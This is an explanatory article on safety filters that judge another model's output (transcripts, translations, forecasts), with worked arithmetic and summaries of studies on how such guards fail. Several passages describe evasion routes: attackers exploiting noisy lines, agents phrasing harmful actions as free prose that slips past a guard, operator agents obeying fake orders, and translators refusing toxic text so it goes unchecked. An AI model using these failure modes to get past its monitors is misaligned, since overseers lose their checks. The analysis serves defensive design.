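# Safety filters that depend on upstream models of uncertain reliability

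## What these filters are and why average accuracy is not enough

A safety filter is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and then allows it, blocks it, or passes it to someone else to decide. Many of these filters receive only another model's account of what they check, such as a transcript, a translation or a guess at the user's age. When that account is wrong, the filter can apply its rules correctly and still let something dangerous through.

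Suppose a bank's voice assistant works directly from the caller's audio, while its safety filter receives only a transcript from a separate speech recognition model. The filter must stop any transfer above 500 dollars until a person has reviewed it. A caller on a bad line asks to transfer 1000 dollars, but the transcript reads "transfer 100". The filter lets the request pass because 100 is below the limit, and the assistant sends 1000. The bank and its rule are invented, but the misheard amount comes from *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious speech, which uses it to illustrate how transcription errors carry over into moderation.

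The design is common. *Protect* (2025), a paper on filters for company AI systems, describes most existing audio systems as transcribing speech first and then running the safety analysis on the text. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2024, running its text moderation classifier over transcripts of both sides of the conversation, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. In OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents*, the checks on the agent's speech also run on a transcript, by default every 100 characters, and the guide warns that transcription of the user's side is "best treated as a rough guide". *Realtime API Guardrails*, the manual for LiteLLM, software that sits between an application and its model provider, describes a check on the caller's words that runs after speech recognition and before the model replies.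 OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during calls with its newer voice models but does not specify whether they run on sound or text.

Developers have decent reasons to work from transcripts. Text is easy to store and inspect. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends chaining speech-to-text, an agent and text-to-speech for work that requires many approvals, partly because developers can then run policy checks between the stages. *Protect* also points out that there is little public, labeled audio for training filters that take sound directly.

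### The general form

An upstream component, which is a model or a sensor, turns an input x into an output z = U(x). The safety filter, or guard, takes z and returns a verdict v = G(z), which is allow, block or abstain. Abstaining means declining to decide the case automatically.

G(z) depends on x only through z, so two inputs that produce the same z get the same verdict, however different they were. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* lists whispered commands, traces of synthetic speech and stress in the voice among the things that transcription discards. A guard that reads only the transcript cannot tell a whispered command from a spoken one, and training the guard further would not help, because the transcript does not record the difference.

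The same design is used well outside voice systems. A moderation system can translate posts into English and run an English toxicity classifier on the result. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) examines this approach across 17 languages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and can use that estimate to place the user automatically in a version with stronger protections. *SafePred* (2026) uses a model to forecast the consequences of an action before a computer-using agent takes it, and the guard acts on the forecast. A robot can use a learned model to estimate from its sensors how close it is to a collision or a fall, with a filter that overrides the motor commands when the estimate passes a limit.

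Forecasting guards match the general form almost symbol for symbol. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one with two equations. A world model, which predicts what an action will do to the surroundings, produces a forecast from the current context, the proposed action and the safety rules. The guard then uses only that forecast to decide whether to admit the action or send it back for revision.

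The upstream step can change the content that the filter judges. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) argues that translation can introduce toxic content or obscure toxic content that was in the original, and that it is especially error-prone with dialect and with text that mixes languages.

### Adequate outputs and per-case reliability

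Upstream models usually come with accuracy figures, such as a speech recognizer's word error rate (the number of word errors per word spoken) or a translator's quality score. These figures don't measure whether an output keeps the information the guard needs for its decision. A transcript can drop every "um" and misspell a street name but still keep all of that information, while a transcript with only one wrong word in forty can lose it if the error is in a "not" or the last zero of an amount. It is therefore more useful to distinguish adequate outputs, which keep the information the guard needs, from corrupted outputs, which lose it.

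Whether a transcript is adequate depends on the rule the filter enforces as well as on the accuracy of the words. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes harms that come from a combination of voice and content, such as sexual content in a child's voice. A word-perfect transcript of such a recording is adequate for enforcing a rule about swearing, but useless for a rule about children because it leaves out the sound of the voice.

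Per-case reliability, r(x) = P(A = 1 | x), is the probability that the output z is adequate given the input x, where A is 1 if z is adequate and 0 if it is not. Average reliability is the mean of r(x) over some collection of inputs, and it is the only one of these numbers that a benchmark test gives directly.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between calls. Suppose the bank's staff check 100 recorded calls by hand. Ninety came from quiet rooms, and 89 of those transcripts were adequate. Ten came from noisy streets, and 6 of those were adequate. Overall, 5% of the transcripts were corrupted, but the rate was about 1% for quiet rooms and 40% for noisy streets, eight times the overall rate. A designer who sets up the guard assuming 95% accuracy for every call will rely far too much on transcripts of street calls and send some quiet-room calls for unnecessary checks.

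Real traffic can be worse than this, because harmful cases may not be spread evenly across the groups. Someone who wants to get past the guard can call from the noisy street on purpose. Harmful content can also cause the upstream model to fail. *Translate, then Detect* identifies refusal as a key risk when a safety-trained language model does the translating, because the model may refuse to translate the toxic text that the guard is meant to catch. Such an upstream model can be excellent on average and still fail mainly on harmful text.

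### Why nobody can look the number up

Nobody can observe r(x), so we can't simply use it in place of the average. Each call happens once and yields one transcript, which is either adequate or not. We therefore record a 1 or a 0, not a probability such as 0.6. Running the recognizer again helps little, since a deterministic model will produce the same transcript.

If the recognizer is deterministic and "given x" means given every detail of the recording, then r(x) is either 0 or 1. The designer has less information than that, such as the noise level, the language, the length of the call, and perhaps a number that the recognizer outputs along with its text. In practice, then, r(x) means the probability given whatever the system can measure before anyone checks the transcript.

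The only way to estimate a probability from ones and zeros is to group cases and count. Someone has to choose the group, and the choice changes the estimate. Suppose an English-speaking caller is on a noisy street, and 60 of the bank's 100 calls were in English. The same hand-checked calls then give four estimates for this caller.

| Group that contains the call | Calls checked | Adequate transcripts | Estimated reliability |
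|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| English calls | 60 | 59 | 98% |
| Noisy-street calls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| English calls from noisy streets | 3 | 2 | 67% |

All four are correct counts. The narrowest group seems like the right one because it matches the caller best, but it holds only three calls. If one of those transcripts had turned out differently, the estimate would be 33% or 100%. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. More data doesn't solve it, because with more calls one could also split by accent or microphone.

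*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that acts on a case only when its prediction looks trustworthy, and calculates how many checked cases it takes to certify that at least 90% of what the gate lets through is correct. Suppose the true figure is 95%, the permitted chance of a false certificate is 5%, and the designer wants an 80% chance of getting the certificate. Certifying one group then takes 179 checked cases, while certifying fifty groups together takes 450 in each, or 22,500 in all. Designers split cases into groups because a single certificate could hide a group on which the gate is unsafe. I don't think any one solution works for every system; designers pick groups large enough to supply the checked cases but narrow enough for the certificates to be informative.

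### Misses, false alarms and confidence signals

A miss is a harmful case that the guard allows, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it blocks. A corrupted output can cause a miss if the recognizer drops a threat, or a false alarm if it turns an innocent word into a slur. But the guard may also reach the right verdict despite a corrupted output, or the wrong verdict from an adequate transcript. The reliability of z and the correctness of the verdict are therefore separate quantities, and deriving one from the other takes some arithmetic.

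Misses and false alarms need separate counts because harmful cases are usually rare. If one call in a hundred is harmful, a filter that allows everything is 99% accurate but misses every harmful call.

Systems cannot obtain r(x), so they use a confidence signal instead, which is any number available at run time that the designer intends to track per-case reliability. Examples include the probability that a recognizer assigns to the words it outputs, the measured noise on the line, and the score from a separate model that grades translations.

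A confidence signal can have good calibration but poor ranking quality, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so if a signal is calibrated, about nine in ten of the transcripts it marks 0.9 turn out adequate. Ranking quality is how well the signal places corrupted outputs below adequate ones, whatever scale it uses. If all 100 of the bank's calls get a score of 0.95, the signal is calibrated on those calls, since 95 of the transcripts were adequate, but it doesn't help find the five bad ones. Halving the scores of a calibrated signal that ranks every call perfectly would ruin its calibration without changing its ranking.

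Whether a filter needs calibrated scores or only a good ranking depends on the job. Ranking is enough to pick out the least reliable tenth of calls. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, make this point about neural networks, whose output scores are often poor probabilities but may still put cases in a sensible order. The designer needs a real probability to weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do. Fixing calibration does not automatically fix ranking, because a correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale leaves every case in the same order (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

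### Abstention, and the two meanings of "coverage"

A guard with a confidence signal can abstain when the signal is low. The case then goes to a fallback, which can be a person, a second check, a stronger or more restricted model, or a default block. For example, when OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, its age-estimation system defaults to the under-18 experience, according to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*. Some adults will therefore get the under-18 experience too.

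An error rate means little without the decided share, which is the fraction of cases the system decides automatically. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) observe in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a classifier can trivially reach zero error by declining to classify anything.

The option to reject goes back to Chow, who published on it in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" and analyzed which combinations of error and share of cases decided a learner can achieve. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. The broader name today is "selective prediction".

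In that literature a selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f gives an answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system should use the answer and 0 if it should abstain. The decided share is φ = E[g(x)], the average of g over all inputs. The error rate on decided cases is

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ,

where y is the true answer and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The same bookkeeping works for transcripts, with a corrupted transcript counting as the mistake. If the bank's guard abstains on every noisy-street call, the decided share falls from 100% to 90%, and the share of corrupted transcripts among the decided calls falls from 5% to 1 in 90, or about 1.1%. The fallback receives ten calls, six of which had perfectly good transcripts.

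A pipeline fits this scheme if we treat the upstream component U and the guard G together as f, so that f(x) = G(U(x)). However, Chow's rule needs the true probability of each possible answer, an assumption that transfers badly to pipelines. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and a guard that treats a faulty transcript as correct will have errors in its probabilities.

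The word "coverage" has two meanings in the literature. Papers on selective prediction use it for the decided share. Papers on conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers instead of a single one, use it for the probability that the set contains the true answer. The methods guarantee this probability under an assumption called exchangeability. Rabanser's thesis uses the word both ways within one chapter. A guard that returns the set "harmful or harmless" for every call has a conformal coverage of 100%, but if it abstains whenever the set holds more than one answer, its decided share is zero.

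## How upstream errors reach the guard's verdict

A guard that reads another model's output can miss a harmful case because it misjudges an adequate output, or because the output is corrupted and lacks the information the guard needs. How much corrupted outputs add to the miss rate depends on how often they occur among harmful cases, which an average over all traffic does not show.

### Working out the miss rate

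Let c be the probability that the upstream output is corrupted when the case is harmful. Let m₁ be the guard's miss rate on harmful cases with adequate outputs, and m₀ its miss rate on harmful cases with corrupted outputs. Every harmful case belongs to one group or the other, so the law of total probability gives the overall miss rate:

m = (1 − c) · m₁ + c · m₀ = m₁ + c · (m₀ − m₁).

In the last form, m₁ is the miss rate the guard would have even with a perfect upstream component, and upstream errors add c times the gap between the two miss rates. A designer can reduce these added misses by making the upstream component corrupt fewer harmful cases, or by making the guard better at handling bad outputs, for example by training it on noisy transcripts. The same formula gives the false alarm rate if we replace harmful cases with harmless ones.

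The hundred calls that the bank's staff checked by hand were too few to estimate these numbers. Suppose the bank checks several thousand calls and sorts them by line quality. Clear calls make up 80% of the traffic, and 2% of their transcripts are corrupted. Noisy calls make up the other 20%, and 30% of their transcripts are corrupted. The overall corruption rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The guard misses 5% of harmful requests when the transcript is adequate and 50% when it is corrupted.

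If harmful requests come in noisy calls as often as other requests do, c is also 7.6%, and the miss rate is 5% + 7.6% × 45% = 8.4%. But suppose 60% of harmful requests come in noisy calls, perhaps because fraudsters have noticed that the guard does worse there. Then c is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%, and the miss rate rises to 13.5%, although neither the recognizer nor the guard has changed. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful calls in each case.

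| | Harmful calls spread like the traffic | 60% of harmful calls on noisy lines |
|---|---|---|
| On clear lines | 800 | 400 |
| On noisy lines | 200 | 600 |
| With adequate transcripts | 924 | 812 |
| With corrupted transcripts | 76 | 188 |
| Missed despite an adequate transcript | 46 | 41 |
| Missed with a corrupted transcript | 38 | 94 |
| Miss rate | 8.4% | 13.5% |

If every fraudster used a noisy line, the miss rate would reach 18.5%.

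The share of harmful calls that come from noisy lines also affects what the bank should fix. Suppose it can either build a guard that never errs on adequate transcripts or halve the recognizer's failures on noisy lines. If harmful calls are as likely as other calls to come from noisy lines, the better guard lowers the miss rate to 3.8% and the better recognizer lowers it only to 7.1%. If 60% of harmful calls come from noisy lines, either option gives a miss rate of 9.4%.

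Measuring c is hard. If one call in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 calls contains about ten harmful ones, and perhaps one or two of those have corrupted transcripts. The bank already has the harmful calls that its guard blocked on file, but corrupted transcripts are underrepresented there because the guard catches a smaller share of those calls. In the 60% case, an estimate from the blocked calls would put c at 10.9% when it is really 18.8%. To get the right number, the bank has to find harmful calls without relying on the guard, or place test calls of its own.

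### Few errors, but the ones that matter

The corruption rate c and the word error rate are different measures, and one can rise sharply while the other barely changes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with a medical scribe, a system that transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a structured note with a triage label. A scribe isn't a safety filter, but its language model, like a guard, receives only the transcript and not the audio.

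The researchers took 272 simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours of audio, and made noisy copies by mixing in background sound at three volumes. Whisper-large-v3, an open speech recognizer from OpenAI, transcribed every version. The same language model, with the same instructions and settings, wrote every note. GPT-5.2 then graded each note from 1 to 5 against a physician-checked reference list of clinical facts for that consultation. Grades of 1 and 2 counted as unsafe.

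With the mildest office, cafeteria and traffic noise, the word error rate rose from 16.54% to 17.25%. The share of unsafe notes doubled from 13.60% to 27.21%, or from 37 consultations to 74.

The researchers' examples show how one or two words can do this. In one transcript, the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb before getting breathless became three or four steps. Pain that had lasted two hours became pain that had lasted two days. In another transcript, the recognizer dropped the "don't" when a patient said they didn't see a circular rash, and the note then recorded the rash.

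Jiang and colleagues also counted new errors in clinical facts and found about 273 for every 100 additional word errors in the mildest background noise. That ratio probably overstates the effect of a single wrong word, because noise can replace one word error with another without changing the total. The doubling of unsafe notes is harder to dismiss, because it covers all unsafe notes, not just new ones, and a note-writer that reacted at random to small changes in wording would have fixed about as many notes as it spoiled. The figures are rough, since the unsafe rate fell slightly to 25.74% in somewhat louder noise before rising to 40.44% in the loudest. Background voices led to far more unsafe notes than background hum did, with 66.91% unsafe even at the mildest level.

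With the mildest background noise, 253 of the 272 consultations kept the triage label they had with clean audio. A monitor that compared the labels would have detected few problems, even though the number of unsafe notes doubled. Stable outputs can also be wrong, as 37 of the notes were before anyone added noise. This matters for guards because it is tempting to check a system by rerunning it on a slightly altered input and looking for agreement.

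As a remedy, the researchers added a step that empties any high-stakes field in the note unless the language model can support it with a word-for-word quotation from the transcript. In the loudest background noise, this cut the unsafe rate from 40.44% to 33.46%. The step can remove details that the language model invented, but not the recognizer's errors, because those are in the transcript and the model can quote them.

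### Errors that cluster on harmful content

The bank example assumed that the recognizer does equally badly on harmful and harmless calls from the same kind of line. Speech recognizers may in fact do worse on harmful speech. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, built a test of safety judges for spoken dialogue, including large audio-language models (LALMs), which take in sound directly. They started from 100 harmless synthetic dialogues. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, and a speech synthesizer spoke the new turn in an imitation of the original voice. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each with a single unsafe turn. Two versions of Whisper then transcribed them, with these word error rates:

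| Turns | Whisper Large | Whisper Base |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.45% | 3.01% |
| Unsafe, all categories | 1.95% | 5.27% |
| General unsafe content | 3.05% | 7.58% |
| Self-harm | 2.83% | 7.25% |
| Deception | 1.80% | 5.13% |
| Dangerous items or activities | 1.80% | 4.82% |
| Violence | 1.55% | 4.13% |
| Hate | 1.53% | 4.06% |
| Sexual content | 1.53% | 4.81% |
| Harassment | 1.51% | 4.42% |

The larger model made about a third more errors on unsafe turns than on safe ones, and the smaller model made three quarters more. Self-harm stands out among the specific categories, because the larger model's error rate there was nearly twice its rate on safe speech. Severity made no clear difference, as the mildest unsafe turns had about as many errors as the most severe.

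The synthesizer doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers had it speak harmless turns again, the error rates rose by only 0.01 and 0.09 points. They suspect the wording of self-harm and general unsafe content is harder to recognize, and they expect the problem to persist with real speech. That is plausible but untested, since synthetic voices are cleaner than telephone calls and don't interrupt each other.

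Even these small error rates, which a designer might reasonably ignore, had a large effect on a judge that reads only text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Ivry and Watanabe measured the judge's sensitivity as the drop in average score from safe dialogues to unsafe ones, at the severity level where the drop was smallest. The drop was 0.457 with the exact text, 0.282 with transcripts from the larger Whisper, and 0.288 with transcripts from the smaller one. The larger Whisper got only about 2% of the words wrong, yet its transcripts reduced the judge's sensitivity by more than a third. Sensitivity fell no further with the smaller Whisper, which made well over twice as many errors.

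The researchers' explanation is that a dialogue contains only a few safety-relevant words, so a small error can erase the evidence, but they didn't count which words the recognizers lost. The measure is a difference between two averages, so it would also shrink if transcript errors made safe dialogues look less safe.

Suppose such clustering means that the bank's harmful calls are corrupted a third more often than other calls on the same kind of line. In the 60% case, c rises from 18.8% to about 25%, and the miss rate rises from 13.5% to 16.3%. These figures are only illustrative, because the one-third comes from the larger Whisper model's word error rates. A benchmark on ordinary speech would not reveal the change.

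### Translators that refuse

When a safety-trained translator refuses to translate a toxic post, the toxicity classifier receives a polite refusal in English instead. The refusal contains nothing toxic, so the classifier will probably pass it.

Suppose 1% of posts are toxic, and the translator refuses 10% of toxic posts and 0.1% of harmless ones. It fails on only about 0.2% of all posts, but refusals alone can raise the guard's miss rate by up to ten percentage points.

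In *Translate, then Detect*, researchers at Meta reduced refusals by training the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B further on translation examples. An automatic detector flagged fewer refusals from the retrained model in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the texts that the original model had apparently refused to translate, and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. All the refusals the detector flagged in the German and Thai samples were real, but only 40% of those in the Levantine Arabic sample were. The extra training also improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text available, but sometimes made it worse in languages with little text.

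A translation model's refusal is easier to notice than a misheard number, because it looks nothing like a translation. A pipeline that recognizes refusals can send the affected posts to a fallback instead of classifying them. It might also count a refusal as weak evidence that the post is harmful.

Despite refusals and other translation errors, translating text into English before classifying it worked better than classifying the original in 13 of 16 languages. This result compares the best translation pipeline with the best original-language classifier trained on a different kind of data, which is usually the only kind available for languages without labeled examples of their own. Translation raised AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance), from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in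 Turkish.

Four of translation's 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean very little because translation only slightly improved scores that stayed below 0.5, which is worse than random. Hindi also scored below 0.5 both ways, and the test data for all five languages came from a single dataset, so the labels may be part of the problem. The comparison also slightly favors translation, because its best result was chosen from more combinations of translator and classifier. With the same classifier throughout, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages. Where a classifier was trained on the same kind of data as the test, translation won in only three of seven. So a designer without suitable training data should probably translate, but should measure the result in each language.

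*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) gives an idea of how much a weak translator can reduce a guard's accuracy. The guard uses a small model to translate text into English and a second model to judge the translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested it on 500 texts that they had translated into 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.2% in English, where the text skips the translator, and 70.4% across the 132 languages. If the judge was right half the time on corrupted translations and kept its English accuracy on the rest, about 57% of the translations must have been corrupted.

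Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and they describe the translator as an added point of failure. They had extended a translation model built for about 50 languages to cover 132, and its translations into English were much worse for the added languages. But the guard could also do badly in the original languages. In French it scored 70.4%, against 87.2% for Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's safety classifier, which classifies French text directly. In Hindi the translating guard scored higher, at 85.0% against 72.8% for Llama Guard.

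Even without a translator, a guard's verdict can depend on the language of the request. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. They translated the user's request, verified the translations, and kept everything else identical, including the agent's actions. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed, after subtracting each guard's own noise, averaged 1.5 percentage points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. With one Turkish instruction, a guard went from blocking 12% of the steps in its tasks to blocking 92%.

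In terms of the formula, the requests were adequate and m₁ changed with the language. A team whose guard does worse in Amharic therefore can't assume that translation errors are the cause. The strongest commercial models barely changed their verdicts, but this is not very reassuring for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave identical verdicts when the researchers withheld the request and so seems to have judged the actions without using it.

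### Output in a form the guard cannot parse

A guard may also fail because the upstream model's output is in the wrong format. Many guards check for specific structures, such as a request to perform an action, a citation of a procedure or a field in a form. If the output expresses the same intention in ordinary prose, the guard's rule may never trigger.

Upstream errors may have reached the guards' verdicts in a simulated nuclear power plant. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents ran the control room while an attacker sent them misleading messages, such as fake orders from the plant manager, over up to ten turns. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions. The simulator checked this from the plant's state, so no model had to judge whether harm had occurred. The researchers could switch on ten layers of guards, including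 limits on who may order what, a two-person rule for serious actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. The operator agents are the upstream component here, because the guards act largely on what the operators write.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the operators, the full set of guards reduced the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that Haiku wrote more of its harmful turns as free prose, which the classifier at the front of the guard system could not sort into any type of action, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is the safety adviser, which has a veto in one of the layers and runs on the same model as the operators. In the logs, the adviser running on Haiku approved many fake orders that the one running on GPT-5.4-mini vetoed, so it may have shared the operators' weaknesses.

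The rise with Haiku is too small to show that the guards did harm. Each percentage comes from about 290 attack sessions with one random seed, and the sampling error on the difference between two of them is around four points. It is safer to conclude that the guards seemed to help GPT-5.4-mini but gave no visible benefit to Haiku. Even with GPT-5.4-mini the benefit was uneven, since in an accident scenario without the safety adviser, the attack success rate rose from 23.6% to 29.2% when the guards were on.

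Developers can test for parsing failures with little effort by starting with harmful actions that the guard blocks, having the upstream model express them in looser forms, and counting how many get through. They also have to decide what the guard does with text it can't classify. If it allows that text by default, m₀ for that text is 100%.

### Forecasts as upstream output

Unlike a transcript, a forecast can't be checked when the guard reads it, because the event hasn't happened yet. Zhao and colleagues studied guards that rely on forecasts of what an AI agent's actions will lead to. They tested agents on digital office work and simulated household chores in three settings. In the "no prediction" setting, the agent worked without forecasts. In the "informed" setting, it could request a forecast for its next action and then do as it liked. In the "constrained" setting, a gate checked each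 eligible action against a forecast, returned risky ones for revision, and checked the revised actions again.

The table gives the main results for four agent models, each of which also made its own forecasts. Rule-keeping is a score from 0 to 100 for staying within limits on tools, resources and information in the office tasks, and completion is a score for getting those tasks done. The last column gives the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and passed all the safety checks.

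| Agent model | Use of forecasts | Rule-keeping (office) | Completion (office) | Safe success (household) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% |
| | Informed | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% |
| | Constrained | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% |
| | Informed | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% |
| | Constrained | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% |
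| | Informed | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% |
| | Constrained | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% |
| | Informed | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% |
| | Constrained | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% |

The gate improved rule-keeping in the office tasks for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but it lowered completion for GLM and GPT. In the household tasks, it helped Gemini a lot but didn't help the others. With forecasts, the agents used 6.3 times as many tokens per office task as without them, and about 3.2 times as many per household task.

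Optional forecasts helped very little. The agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs. In the office tasks, they usually changed their next action after getting a forecast (88% to 95% of the time), but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra's safe success was 22.0% in the informed setting and 27.5% without forecasts, even though it never asked for a forecast. The difference must come from chance or from the mere presence of the option to request one, which suggests how far these percentages can move for reasons unrelated to prediction. The office scores seem steadier, as Qwen's three baseline scores without forecasts range from 76.8 to 78.8. A gain of two or three points is therefore weak evidence, but Qwen's eight-point gain with the gate is probably real. When Qwen received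 forecasts from Gemini or DeepSeek instead of its own, the gate's gain was only 2.7 and 3.7 points, respectively.

In a separate test on recorded runs, seven forecasting models predicted whether a particular future action would be risky. They forecast up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy held fairly steady. This can happen because most actions are harmless, so a model that misses more of the risky ones loses little accuracy.

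The test was strict because a forecaster had to pick the exact step and guess what the agent would do before it. If it predicted a data leak at the third action and the leak came at the fourth, it scored both a false alarm and a miss, even though a guard could have used the warning. The weak recall at long range is a reason not to rely on such forecasts for precise timing, but it may understate how often they contain a useful warning. The decline also didn't affect every model. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate agents' surroundings, stayed fairly stable when it forecast each step directly.

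The researchers then corrupted the forecasts. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, filled it with padding, or reversed the whole forecast so that "risky" became "safe" and vice versa. Compared with genuine forecasts, unrelated text raised Qwen's rule-keeping score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. An agent that does almost nothing breaks very few rules, so rule-keeping scores were high with reversed forecasts even though completion was very low. Qwen scored 90.1 for rule-keeping and 13.7 for completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7.

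Four of the five corruptions left the forecaster's yes-or-no judgment of risk in place, and the gate acts on that judgment. Those four tests show that Qwen didn't need a sensible explanation to keep its safety gain, but they didn't test whether it needed a correct judgment, so they don't show that the forecasts were worthless. For Gemini, removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both scores, so the explanations apparently did help.

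In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate the actual result instead of a forecast. Qwen scored 84.7 for rule-keeping, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and 78.3 for completion. One likely reason rule-keeping did not improve much is that checking a single action gives the gate little information about what the agent will do several steps later.

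Forecasts can also change while the danger stays the same. In one household run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip, and the forecast included advice to switch the strip off first. The strip had no working switch in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast risk was 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, although the forecast still listed the strip as live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

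When a team adds a forecaster and a gate and its safety score goes up, the gain could come from correct forecasts, from a gate that makes the agent reconsider, or from one that blocks so much that the agent gets less done. A useful control would keep the number of "risky" judgments the same but shuffle them at random among the actions. If the shuffled gate gave the same safety at the same level of task completion, the gain would not be due to the content of the forecasts. None of the five corruptions does this, because four keep the original judgments and the reversal also changes how often the gate blocks. We therefore still don't know how much of Qwen's eight-point gain came from the content of its forecasts.

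The check is easier for transcripts and translations because a person can produce an adequate version. Running the guard on harmful cases with human transcripts gives an estimate of m₁, and running it on the same cases with machine transcripts gives m. The difference measures how much the upstream component worsens the guard's performance.

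## Estimating how reliable a single case is

The bank's staff can check a transcript by listening to the call, but the guard has to decide before anyone has listened, so it needs a confidence signal for each transcript. There are six common ways to get one.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upstream model's own probabilities | The input | A probability for each word or label | The model's output probabilities, which some providers hide |
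| Stated confidence | The input and a request to rate the answer | A number, such as 90 out of 100 | Ordinary access to a language model |
| Agreement | The same input, several times or to several models | The share of outputs that match | Ordinary access, at several times the cost |
| A probe | Activations inside the upstream model | An estimated probability that the output is right | The model's internals and labeled examples |
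| Input quality | The raw input | A noise level, a language or a sharpness score | The raw input only |
| A separate error predictor | The output, preferably with the input | An estimated probability that the output is right | Labeled examples of right and wrong outputs |

### Where each signal misleads

A speech recognizer already computes a probability for every token, which is a word or a piece of one, so using these probabilities takes no extra computation. But they measure confidence in the wording, not in whether the transcript is adequate. If 39 words have a probability of 0.99 and the amount has 0.5, the average is still 0.98. The bank would do better to use the lowest probability among the words its rule depends on. Even that fails when the recognizer gives a wrong word a high probability. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) examines this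 problem by looking for wrong tokens to which Whisper gave a probability of at least 0.7.

A model can assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested language models with their reasoning mode on and off. In some cases, a higher answer probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. An attacker can also manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors while its accuracy stays high, as Rabanser shows.

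Stated confidence can be used without access to a model's probabilities, but its reliability depends heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model was almost perfectly calibrated on average at spotting such portraits. However, its confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it gave limited help in finding the mistakes. Stated confidence is less informative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, a common size for guards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

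Using agreement among repeated samples to judge reliability assumes that an uncertain model will give varying answers, so it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between agreement and correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a frontier model was wrong on 48% of the questions where its samples agreed at least 80% of the time. Reasoning seems to make this worse. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, which covered 74,944 samples, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Asking different models can help, as *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found, but it can't reveal an error that all of them make.

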